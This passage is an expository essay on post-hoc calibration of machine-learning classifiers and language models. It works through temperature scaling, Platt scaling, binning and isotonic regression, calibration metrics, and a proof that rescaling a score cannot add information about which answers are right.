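# Whether temperature scaling and other post-hoc calibration can restore information a model never had

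## What calibration is and how it is corrected after training

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a forecaster or model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Machine-learning models assign probabilities to nearly everything they output, from the label of an image to the next word of a sentence, and these probabilities are often too high. The usual remedy is post-hoc calibration, which leaves the trained model unchanged and uses labelled examples that played no part in its training to fit a small function that converts its scores into better-calibrated probabilities. The most popular such function, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number. Few people dispute that post-hoc calibration often works, but there is disagreement about what it can do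 for a model that goes wrong because it lacks a fact.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 74 right. The questions fall into three groups by difficulty, and the last three columns show three ways of assigning scores to the same answers.

| Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Scores A | Scores B | Scores C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 90% | 99% | 74% |
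| 30 | 21 | 70% | 70% | 95% | 74% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 40% | 80% | 74% |

Scores A are calibrated because, for every score s that occurs, a fraction s of the answers with that score are right, or P(right | score = s) = s. Scores B are overconfident throughout. Scores C are also calibrated, since every answer has a score of 74% and 74% of the answers are right.

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is 74% in all three columns because the answers are the same. A more accurate model can be worse calibrated than a less accurate one. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares a small, old network design (LeNet) with a much deeper, newer one (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes. The newer network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average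 confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' numerical level. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table contains 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Under scores A, the right answer has the higher score in 1,197 pairs and the two answers tie in 510, so the AUROC is (1,197 + 255) / 1,924, or about 0.755. Scores B have the same AUROC because they rank the answers in the same order. Under scores C, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

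Scores C come from a forecaster who always states the base rate. They are calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues point out in *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace all its scores with the base rate.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by score and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The points for scores B lie below it because only 90% of answers are right where the average score is 99%, 70% where it is 95%, and 40% where it is 80%. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a handful of answers.

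The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m, acc is their accuracy and conf is their average score. With one bin per group, scores B have an ECE of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20. Scores A and C have an ECE of zero.

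ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, and 90% confidence to an equal number of answers that are right 60% of the time. In a single wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. With two bins that separate the groups, it is 0.30. Very narrow bins overstate miscalibration. A bin that holds one answer with a score of 0.7 shows a gap of 0.3 or 0.7 even when 0.7 is the right probability. Berta and colleagues also object to using ECE to choose between corrections, because it favours methods that use binning and does not account for lost discrimination.

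They rank methods by a proper scoring rule instead, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when one states the true probability. The Brier score is the average of (s − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of −ln s over right answers and −ln(1 − s) over wrong ones; for a classifier with many options, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true option. If the true probability is 0.7, for example, the expected Brier score from stating s is 0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s² = 0.21 + (s − 0.7)², which is lowest at s = 0.7, as a proper rule requires. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A wrong answer with a score of 100% has a loss of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite loss under log loss, which is why Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score for ranking.

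| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores A | 0 | 0.755 | 0.156 | 0.480 |
| Scores B | 0.200 | 0.755 | 0.211 | 0.726 |
| Scores C | 0 | 0.500 | 0.192 | 0.573 |

The uninformative scores C do better than the informative scores B on both proper scoring rules. Each rule adds a penalty for miscalibrated probabilities to a penalty for poor separation between cases. Scores B do badly because their probabilities are miscalibrated, while scores C are penalized for not separating the cases at all.

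### Temperature scaling

A classifier does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer outputs one real number per option, the logit $z_k$, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one: $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T first:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model assigns logits of 3, 1 and 0 to three options. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. At T = 2, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The first option is still the most likely, but the ratio of its probability to the second option's falls from 7.4 to its square root, 2.7. The probabilities approach equality as T grows, and the top option's probability approaches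 100% as T approaches zero.

To fit T, one picks the value that minimizes the log loss on held-out labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. At that minimum, the model's actual log loss equals the log loss one would expect if its rescaled probabilities were true. If the model gets every held-out example right, the best T is zero, which means total certainty, and with a small set this makes overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

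Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which fits a single number, to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 used the same rescaling to test whether probabilities vary too much or too little.

Temperature scaling adjusts every score with a single number, T, and can only partly correct Scores B. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, it divides the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), by T. The T that minimises log loss on the 100 answers is about 2.6, which moves the scores from 99%, 95% and 80% to about 85%, 75% and 63%. Log loss falls from 0.726 to 0.509 and ECE from 0.200 to 0.086, a large improvement, but the hardest group still has a score of 63% when it should be 40%. No other T can close that gap, because a score above 50% has positive log-odds, and dividing them by a positive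 number keeps them positive, so the score stays above 50%.

T never changes the order of the options within a question, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits with this property. When there are more than two options, however, T can change the order of top scores across questions. For example, if one question has option probabilities of 52%, 24% and 24% and another has 50%, 49% and 1%, their top scores at T = 2 become 42% and 47%, which reverses their order. This happens because each rescaled top score also depends on the other logits, which can't be recovered from the original top score alone.

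People also set a "temperature" when they generate text with a language model. It enters the same formula as the fitted T, but they choose it by hand, without using labels, to make the output more or less varied. A sampling temperature of 0.8 therefore affects which words the model produces but does not indicate how often they are right.

### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

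Platt scaling, which John Platt devised in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, fits two numbers, a and b. It turns a logit z into σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back into a probability. With b = 0 it reduces to two-outcome temperature scaling. The shift b, which temperature scaling lacks, can move all scores up or down together and carry them across 50%. On scores B, a = 0.81 and b = −1.53 give 90.0%, 70.2% and 40.0%, which are almost exactly right. Versions for many classes exist, and the most general of them is matrix scaling. On the ResNet whose ECE temperature scaling cut to 1.3%, Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling raised the ECE to 25.5%, because its thousands of parameters overfitted the small held-out set.

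Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of held-out answers in that bin that were right. Because it uses no formula, it can follow a curve of any shape, including one in which higher scores go with lower accuracy, so it can reverse the order of answers. It can also erase differences between scores. With ten equal bins, the scores of 99% and 95% land in the same bin and both become 82.5%. The binned scores have no calibration error on those 100 answers, but their AUROC drops from 0.755 to 0.677.

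Isotonic regression falls between the two. It fits the step function with the lowest squared error on the held-out outcomes, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower corrected value. Unlike temperature scaling, it can adjust parts of the range differently, for instance by lowering the middle scores and raising the top ones, and on scores B it recovers 90%, 70% and 40% exactly. When answers with higher scores are right less often than answers with lower scores, it pools them and assigns their average accuracy to all of them. For example, if answers with a score of 80% are right 75% of the time and an equal number with a score of 90% are right only 65% of the time, both groups get a corrected value of 70%.

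More flexible correction methods have not always produced better results. Berta and colleagues tested dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Smooth, formula-based corrections did best, with Platt scaling on logits among the best for two-class problems, while binning methods often gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Their benchmark contains no language models, for which it is less obvious what score to calibrate.

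### Which scores a language model has

A language model is a classifier over tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. At each step it assigns every token a logit, and the softmax turns these logits into next-token probabilities. The model is calibrated at this level if its probabilities match how often tokens occur in text, so that tokens given a 10% probability come next 10% of the time. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still be wrong about the world. Mattei and Loureiro, summarising earlier work, report that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated both on next tokens and on the correctness of answers, and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning disturb this calibration.

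Temperature scaling applies directly to multiple-choice questions, because the probabilities of the option letters can be treated as the output of a small classifier. Free-form answers are harder because many strings have the same meaning. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, define the probability of an answer as the sum over all strings that express it, so that every way of writing "France" counts. They also warn that this probability need not estimate the chance of an event. If a biased coin favours heads, a model tuned to give the best single answer should put all its probability on "heads", although the coin sometimes lands tails. That 100% is correct as a choice of answer but overconfident as an estimate of the chance of being right.

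In practice nobody can add up the probabilities of every phrasing of an answer, so researchers score the phrasing the model produced. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of its token probabilities and shows that this score depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and computed the score twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Average ECE hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the scores went from too low to too high. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. AUROC depends only on how the score orders the answers, so rescaling a single score could not have raised it, and the second prompt must have produced a score that ranked the answers better. Anyone who recalibrates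 a token score therefore has to choose a prompt first and keep it constant. The choice of ECE estimator mattered much less, shifting the comparison between token scores and stated confidence by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for the change of prompt.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out, such as "80%", along with its answer. It needs no access to logits and so works with closed commercial models. In a variant called P(True), the model gets its finished answer back and has to give the probability that it is true. Agreement among samples is a fourth kind of score. One asks the same question K more times and counts how many of the new answers match the original:

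$$s = \frac{\text{number of matching samples}}{K}$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refinement called semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these signals on 99 trivia questions. For the model DeepSeek Flash, stated confidence did well on every count, with an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956. The other two signals came apart:

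| DeepSeek Flash, 99 questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
| Agreement of three samples | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |

P(True) ranks right answers above wrong ones far more reliably than agreement does, although agreement has the better ECE and Brier score. P(True) is mostly too low, averaging 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right, so an upward correction might remove much of its error. These figures are rough because the sample has only nine wrong answers. For the second model in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, P(True) beat agreement on all three measures.

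An agreement score based on three samples can take only four values. All three samples agreed on four of DeepSeek's nine errors, so those errors scored 1, the same as right answers with full agreement. Temperature scaling cannot change a score of 1, because its log-odds are infinite. Histogram binning could lower it, but by the same amount for the four errors as for every right answer with that score.

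## Why rescaling a score cannot add information

DeepSeek's four errors with full agreement are an instance of a general limit. A correction is a function of the score, so it gives equal scores the same output. Everyone in the debate over post-hoc calibration accepts this, but they disagree about how much it matters in practice. Discussing that requires an exact statement of the limit and a way to measure the error that remains after the best possible correction.

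### The inequality and its proof

Let X be a model's input, for instance the text of a question, and let Y be the outcome: 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model computes a score S = f(X), and the correction g turns it into g(S). The mutual information I(Y; S) measures how far knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when score and outcome are unrelated. The limit is a chain of two inequalities:

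$$I(Y; g(S)) \le I(Y; S) \le I(Y; X)$$

The corrected score contains at most as much information about the outcome as the original score, which contains at most as much as the input.

A short proof goes by way of losses. Choose any proper scoring rule, and let L(Z) be the lowest expected loss within reach of a forecaster who sees only Z. A forecaster who sees only g(S) applies some rule h to it and states h(g(S)). A forecaster who sees S can state the same number, by applying g first and then h, and may have better options as well. So L(S) is never above L(g(S)). Likewise, anyone who sees X can compute f(X) and copy whatever forecast someone else bases on S. Hence

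$$L(X) \le L(S) \le L(g(S))$$

If g is one-to-one, meaning that it never gives two different scores the same value, a forecaster can recover S from g(S). Then L(g(S)) = L(S), and the correction neither adds nor removes information.

The information inequality is the loss inequality applied to log loss. The lowest expected log loss for someone who knows nothing about the individual case is the entropy H(Y). For someone who sees Z, it is the conditional entropy H(Y | Z). Mutual information is defined as the difference, I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z). Subtracting each term of the loss inequality from H(Y) reverses the inequalities and gives the chain above.

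In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove for every proper scoring rule that correcting a score can reduce the loss only to a certain limit. The correction that reaches this limit is g\*(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s), the share of right answers among all cases with score s. Any correction must give all of those cases the same number, and under a proper rule the best single number is their average outcome. A calibrated score already equals that average, so no correction can improve it.

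For the 100 answers in the earlier table, the best constant forecast, 74%, has a log loss of 0.573, and scores A have 0.480. Scores A therefore hold 0.093 nats of information about which answers are right (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Scores B hold the same amount, because their values of 99%, 95% and 80% correspond one-to-one to A's 90%, 70% and 40%. Scores C hold none. Before correction, B has a worse log loss than C, but only B can be corrected to match A.

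### What the held-out labels contribute

The labels used to fit g are themselves information about the world, sometimes thousands of facts that the model never had, and they do improve the forecasts. But once fitted, g is a fixed function, so the proof still applies. The labels determine what a score of 0.95 turns into. If two new questions both have a score of 0.95, the labels of other questions can't show which of the two answers is right.

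Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show that T can be fitted from labels and one bit of information about each score. They consider language models that answer two-option questions through an interface that hides the probabilities. For each labelled question, they draw a random threshold and add a matching constant to the logit of one answer, so that the model's reply reveals whether the hidden score is above the threshold. From these bits and the labels, they construct an objective with the same expected value as the log loss that one normally minimizes to find T, though with more noise. One can estimate T without seeing any individual score because T describes the whole population of questions.

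In theory, the inequality allows a score to keep all the information the input carries about Y. A network's score has many decimal places, and two different questions will rarely get exactly the same number. If every input had its own score, f would be one-to-one, S would identify X, and I(Y; S) would equal I(Y; X), a case Berta and colleagues include in their results. A correction could then turn 0.9500001 into 0.9 and 0.9500002 into 0.3, and both could be correct. But fitting such a correction would require labels for practically every input that will ever occur. The corrections used in practice are smooth curves or step functions with a limited number of steps, and they treat nearly equal scores nearly alike. In practice, then, "the same score" has to mean scores that the correction does not separate, and the relevant limit is the lowest loss within the family of corrections that the held-out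 data can support.

### Calibration, grouping and irreducible loss

How much a correction can repair depends on what the loss consists of. Let Q = P(Y = 1 | X) be the true probability given everything in the input, and let C = P(Y = 1 | S) be the average of Q among cases with the same score. The gap between score and outcome is then a sum of three gaps, S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y), and the expected Brier score splits in the same way:

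$$\mathbb{E}(S-Y)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

Squaring the sum also produces cross terms, but these average to zero. Among cases with the same input X, Y averages to Q, so the last gap averages to zero. The other two gaps are fixed once X is fixed, so their products with the last gap also average to zero. Among cases with the same score, Q averages to C and the first gap is fixed, so the product of the first and middle gaps averages to zero too.

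The calibration loss comes from scores that differ from the average outcome among the cases that share them, and the correction g\* removes all of it. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with equal scores. The irreducible loss would remain even if the model output Q every time. Grouping and irreducible loss together make up the refinement loss, which is L(S) in the proof. The loss splits the same way under other proper scoring rules, with another measure of distance replacing the squared difference. For log loss, this measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

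Berta and colleagues credit Sanders (1963) with separating calibration from refinement in the Brier score. Murphy (1973) rewrote refinement as the loss of the best constant forecast minus a term for how far the calibrated scores vary around that forecast. Bröcker (2009) extended both decompositions to all proper scoring rules, and Kull and Flach (2015) added the grouping and irreducible terms. Papers still use these terms differently. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, uses "refinement loss" for the irreducible part alone and counts grouping loss as part of calibration loss.

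A correction that merges scores increases the grouping loss. The ten-bin histogram that merged scores B of 99% and 95% raised the refinement loss on the 100 answers from 0.156 to 0.1635. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) proves that binning adds exactly the variance of the calibrated scores inside the bins. Here that variance is 0.0094 in a bin with 80% of the answers, which accounts for the increase of 0.0075. Binning still lowered the total loss on scores B because they were so badly calibrated, but the same merger would only have raised the loss on scores A.

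### A worked example

Suppose a model answers questions about a software library. Half of the questions come from users of an old release that the model's training data covered, and it gets 90% of these right. The other half come from users of a newer release, and it gets 30% of these right. Every question includes the release number, but the model gives all its answers a score of 0.95, regardless of the release.

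Overall, 60% of the answers are right, so the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. The calibration loss is (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225. The true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, each lie 0.3 from their average, so the grouping loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

A temperature of about 7.26 perfectly calibrates the score by reducing its log-odds from about 2.94 (a probability of 0.95) to 0.405 (a probability of 0.6).

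| | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.95 for all | 0.1225 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.3625 | 1.229 |
| After scaling, 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| True probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.468 |

Temperature scaling has removed a third of the Brier score and nearly half of the log loss, a large gain from fitting one number. But users still can't tell which answers to check, because the score is the same for every question. I(Y; S) is therefore zero before and after the correction, while I(Y; X) is 0.673 − 0.468 = 0.205 nats.

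More labels would not reduce the grouping loss, which stays at 0.09. They would only make the estimated share of right answers more accurate. With 100 labelled questions, the estimate typically misses the true share of 0.6 by about 0.05, which adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier score. With 10,000, the addition is negligible.

Scores and labels alone aren't enough to measure the grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of patients made up of two subgroups. Everyone in the first has cancer, but only 20% of the second do. For the average to be 0.6, the subgroups must be the same size. The grouping loss is then 0.16 and the irreducible loss 0.08, for the same total of 0.24 as in the software example. A held-out set that records only scores and outcomes looks identical in the two examples, with a single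 score and 60% of cases positive. Telling them apart requires other information about the cases, so methods for measuring grouping loss split cases with equal scores according to other features of the input.

### "Irreducible" depends on the input

Now suppose the users leave the release number out of their questions and nothing else in the text reveals it. The model's answers and scores stay the same, and so does the Brier score of 0.3625. But the best possible forecast from the input is now 0.6 for every question. The irreducible loss grows to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the grouping loss is zero.

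Tasche gives the general rule. Let $Q_{\text{less}}$ be the true probability given a smaller set of facts and $Q_{\text{more}}$ the true probability given a larger set that contains the smaller one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{less}}(1-Q_{\text{less}})] = \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{more}}(1-Q_{\text{more}})] + \mathbb{E}(Q_{\text{more}}-Q_{\text{less}})^2$$

With the release number as the extra fact, this becomes 0.24 = 0.15 + 0.09. When the users put the number back into their questions, 0.09 moves from the irreducible loss to the grouping loss. The model's total loss stays the same as long as it ignores the number, but a new model, or a correction that uses the release number, could now recover the 0.09. A correction that uses only the score could not recover it, whether or not the questions include the number.

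The term "irreducible" refers only to what the input leaves open, including missing facts that someone could supply. The word can therefore mislead, because it suggests chance, as with a coin toss. Someone who has the documentation of both releases can look up whether a given answer about a software library is right. If the input included that documentation, the irreducible loss would be zero, and the whole 0.24 would be grouping loss for a model that ignored it.

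A low irreducible loss also doesn't guarantee that a correction will do well, because it doesn't measure how much of the input's information reaches the score. Tasche proves that the grouping loss is zero if the score puts all cases in the same order as their true probabilities, with ties only where the true probabilities are equal. Recalibration then recovers Q. Calibration researchers have often assumed that classifiers rank cases this way. Tasche finds it plausible that positives are more frequent on average at higher scores, but much less plausible that the ranking holds case by case given everything in the input. He quotes Kull and Flach's advice to train a new model when the ranking fails.

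### Offsets, base rates and better answers

Some corrections do seem to add information, most plainly an offset. Suppose the share of right answers in the software example drops to 70% for the old release and 10% for the new one, so that the average is 40%, and the model still gives 0.95 throughout. Temperature scaling can't move the score below 0.5, so even an infinite T leaves a calibration loss of (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. Platt scaling includes an offset and can reach 0.4 exactly. Berta and colleagues find the same in a simple model with two bell-shaped classes and a linear classifier, where rescaling alone removes all calibration loss if the classes are equally common and centred on zero, but the correction otherwise also needs an offset.

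The offset adds the new base rate, which the model lacked, from the held-out labels. To that extent, post-hoc calibration can supply a missing fact, which is useful when a model moves to a population with a different base rate. But because the base rate describes the population as a whole, the offset moves both releases to 0.4 together, and the grouping loss is still 0.09.

An offset can even raise accuracy. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on every yes-or-no question, but "yes" is correct only 40% of the time. Correcting the probability to 0.4 changes every answer to "no", which raises its accuracy from 40% to 60%, even though the model still gives every question the same probability.

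AUROC can rise too, if the correction can reverse the order of scores. In the earlier example, the model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 60%, and 60% of the time when its confidence is 90%, which gives an AUROC of 0.30. Histogram binning swaps the two values and raises the AUROC to 0.70. The original score held just as much information as the corrected one, because reliably ranking cases in reverse is as informative as reliably ranking them correctly. Binary temperature scaling never changes the order, because it is one-to-one and increasing. Plaud and colleagues conclude that any improvement it makes in expected log loss comes entirely from reducing the calibration loss.

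### Why only temperature scaling leaves every answer unchanged

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes an answer. They consider all corrections of the form Wz + b, where z is the list of K logits, W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K offsets. Matrix scaling allows any W and b. In temperature scaling, b is zero and W multiplies every logit by 1/T.

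Suppose a correction of this form preserves hard predictions, meaning that for every z, the largest entries of Wz + b are in the same positions as the largest entries of z, ties included. A few simple lists of logits are enough to show what form W and b must take.

1. Set all logits to 0. All options tie, so they must also tie after the correction, and all entries of b are equal. The softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so b has no effect.
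2. Set the logits of options i, j and k to 1 and the rest to 0. Options i and k tie, so $w_{ii} + w_{ij} + w_{ik} = w_{ki} + w_{kj} + w_{kk}$. Now set only i and k to 1, which gives $w_{ii} + w_{ik} = w_{ki} + w_{kk}$. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $w_{ij} = w_{kj}$. So all entries in column j, apart from the one on the diagonal, equal the same number $a_j$. (With two options each column has only one such entry, and this step is unnecessary.)
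3. Set all logits to 1. All options tie, so every row of W has the same sum. The sum of row i is $w_{ii} - a_i$ plus the total of all the $a_j$, so $w_{ii} - a_i$ is the same number β for every i.
4. The corrected logits are therefore βz plus the constant $\sum_j a_j z_j$, which the softmax again ignores. If only one option has a logit of 1, it must stay on top, so β is positive. What remains is temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

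The theorem covers every possible list of logits, but on a particular data set a small offset may well leave all the answers unchanged. The theorem also covers only linear corrections. Mattei and Loureiro point to nonlinear ones that are more flexible and still preserve every answer, for example by letting T depend on the case. Preserving the answers is also different from preserving the information, since a matrix that swaps the logits of two options loses no information but can ruin the accuracy.

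### How T can reorder answers across questions

Changing the temperature T can reorder top scores across questions, which can look like new information. For example, two questions might have ten options each. The first has logits of 2 and 1.9 for the leading options and −10 for the other eight. The second has a logit of 2 for one option and 0 for the other nine.

| | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 0.5 |
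|---|---|---|
| Question 1: two close rivals | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| Question 2: one leader, nine equal rivals | 0.451 | 0.858 |

At T = 1 the first answer has the higher score. The order flips when T falls below about 0.86, because a low temperature suppresses the second answer's nine distant rivals much more than the first answer's one close rival. If the second kind of answer is right more often, lowering T improves the AUROC of the top scores, and the top score at T = 0.5 then holds more information about which answers are right than the top score at T = 1.

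This does not conflict with the inequality, because the new top score depends on all ten logits, not just on the old top score. Temperature scaling is one-to-one on the full list of probabilities, since raising each rescaled probability to the power T and normalizing again recovers the original list. The information was therefore in the list from the start. Keeping only the top probability discards most of the list, and T affects which information is kept. A test of whether recalibration has improved discrimination should compare it with a method that can use the whole list, because a gain in the AUROC of top scores may only make up for information that the comparison had discarded.

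### Corrections that read more than the score

A correction that uses another input V besides the score is not bound by the limit on g(S). The corrected score g(S, V) can carry up to I(Y; S, V), which may be well above I(Y; S). In the original software example, answers are right 90% of the time for the old release and 30% for the new one. Suppose the correction also uses a guess at the user's release that is right 80% of the time for each release. It can then assign 0.78 to answers where the guess is "old" and 0.42 where it is "new", which reduces the grouping loss from 0.09 to 0.0576. Using the release number itself would reduce the loss to zero.

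*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (Liu et al., 2024) describes a correction for image classifiers that aims to give right answers high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier's output for an image was little help in telling the two apart, so they also run the classifier on altered copies of the image, for instance rotated, in greyscale or with shifted colours. A small network takes the probabilities the classifier gives the original's leading classes on these copies and sets a temperature for that one image, on the principle that an answer that survives the alterations is more likely to be right. In their illustration, which is a single chosen image, a classifier misclassifies a cat with a confidence of 0.455. A correction trained with log loss raises this to 0.538, and theirs lowers it to 0.292. Because the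 temperature depends on the altered copies, two images with identical logits can get different scores, which is impossible with an ordinary temperature.

Kim and Kang used a longer prompt to get a second score from the model, and the limit on functions of the first score does not apply to that second score either.

Both methods use information that was in the input but missing from the original score, so they can reduce only the grouping loss. The same is true of corrections that read a model's internal states, since the model computes those from X too. If V is a function of X, the second half of the chain still applies, and I(Y; S, V) is at most I(Y; X). I(Y; S, V) can exceed that bound only if V comes from outside the input, as when someone looks up which release the user has installed.

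## The case for training first and calibrating afterwards

Defenders of post-hoc calibration think rescaling can fix much of a model's overconfidence. In their view, training inflates the model's scores without spoiling their order, and one fitted number can bring the scores back down. They accept that this correction adds no information about individual cases, and they rely on training to provide it. They therefore recommend training the model until its scores separate the cases as well as possible, and only then correcting the scores' numerical level.

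### How overfitting inflates scores

Training a classifier usually means adjusting its weights to lower the log loss on the training examples. For an example whose true option is y, that loss is

$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly, so that $z_y$ is always the largest logit. Multiplying every logit by the same factor α > 1 widens the gaps between $z_y$ and the other logits, which shrinks every term of the sum. The training loss therefore falls, although no answer has changed, and it keeps falling as α grows, however large the logits already are.

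Suppose a two-option model gets all its training examples right but only 80% of new ones, and gives every answer it chooses, right or wrong, log-odds of α. Unlike the training examples, the new data limit how large α should be, because the model gets some of them wrong. As α grows, the gain on a right answer soon shrinks to almost nothing, while the loss on a wrong answer grows roughly in proportion to α.

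| α | Score | Training log loss | Test log loss | Test accuracy | T that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.500 | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.649 | 80% | 2.16 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.202 | 80% | 4.33 |

The test loss more than doubles while the accuracy stays the same. Dividing the logits by T brings the loss back to 0.500 in every row, because the only error was that they had been multiplied by a constant.

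Real networks enlarge their logits less neatly than this, and they keep learning as they do it. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer ResNet through training on CIFAR-100. After a cut in the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test error and test log loss both dropped at once. The log loss then climbed again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting in its probabilities while still getting better at classifying images, so stopping early to protect the probabilities would have given up two points of accuracy.

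Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and batch normalization (a technique that standardizes the signals inside a network during training). It improved with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. These results fit the account above, because bigger networks separate their training data more easily and weight decay holds the logits down, but Guo and colleagues say they can't claim causality.

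Their results with temperature scaling are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks date from 2017 or earlier, but they are still the standard evidence for the method. Here is a selection, with the ECE before and after:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small images | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.4% | 1.2% |
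| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| 20 News, articles by topic | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters, articles by topic | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of dataset and network tested. The exception was Reuters, where the ECE was already close to zero.

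A less quoted result from the same experiments seems to me to be stronger evidence about the cause.

Vector scaling fits a separate factor and offset for each class, so it can scale some classes more than others. The fitted factors were nearly the same for every class, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional". A roughly uniform enlargement of the logits would produce this pattern.

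### Stopping at the best refinement

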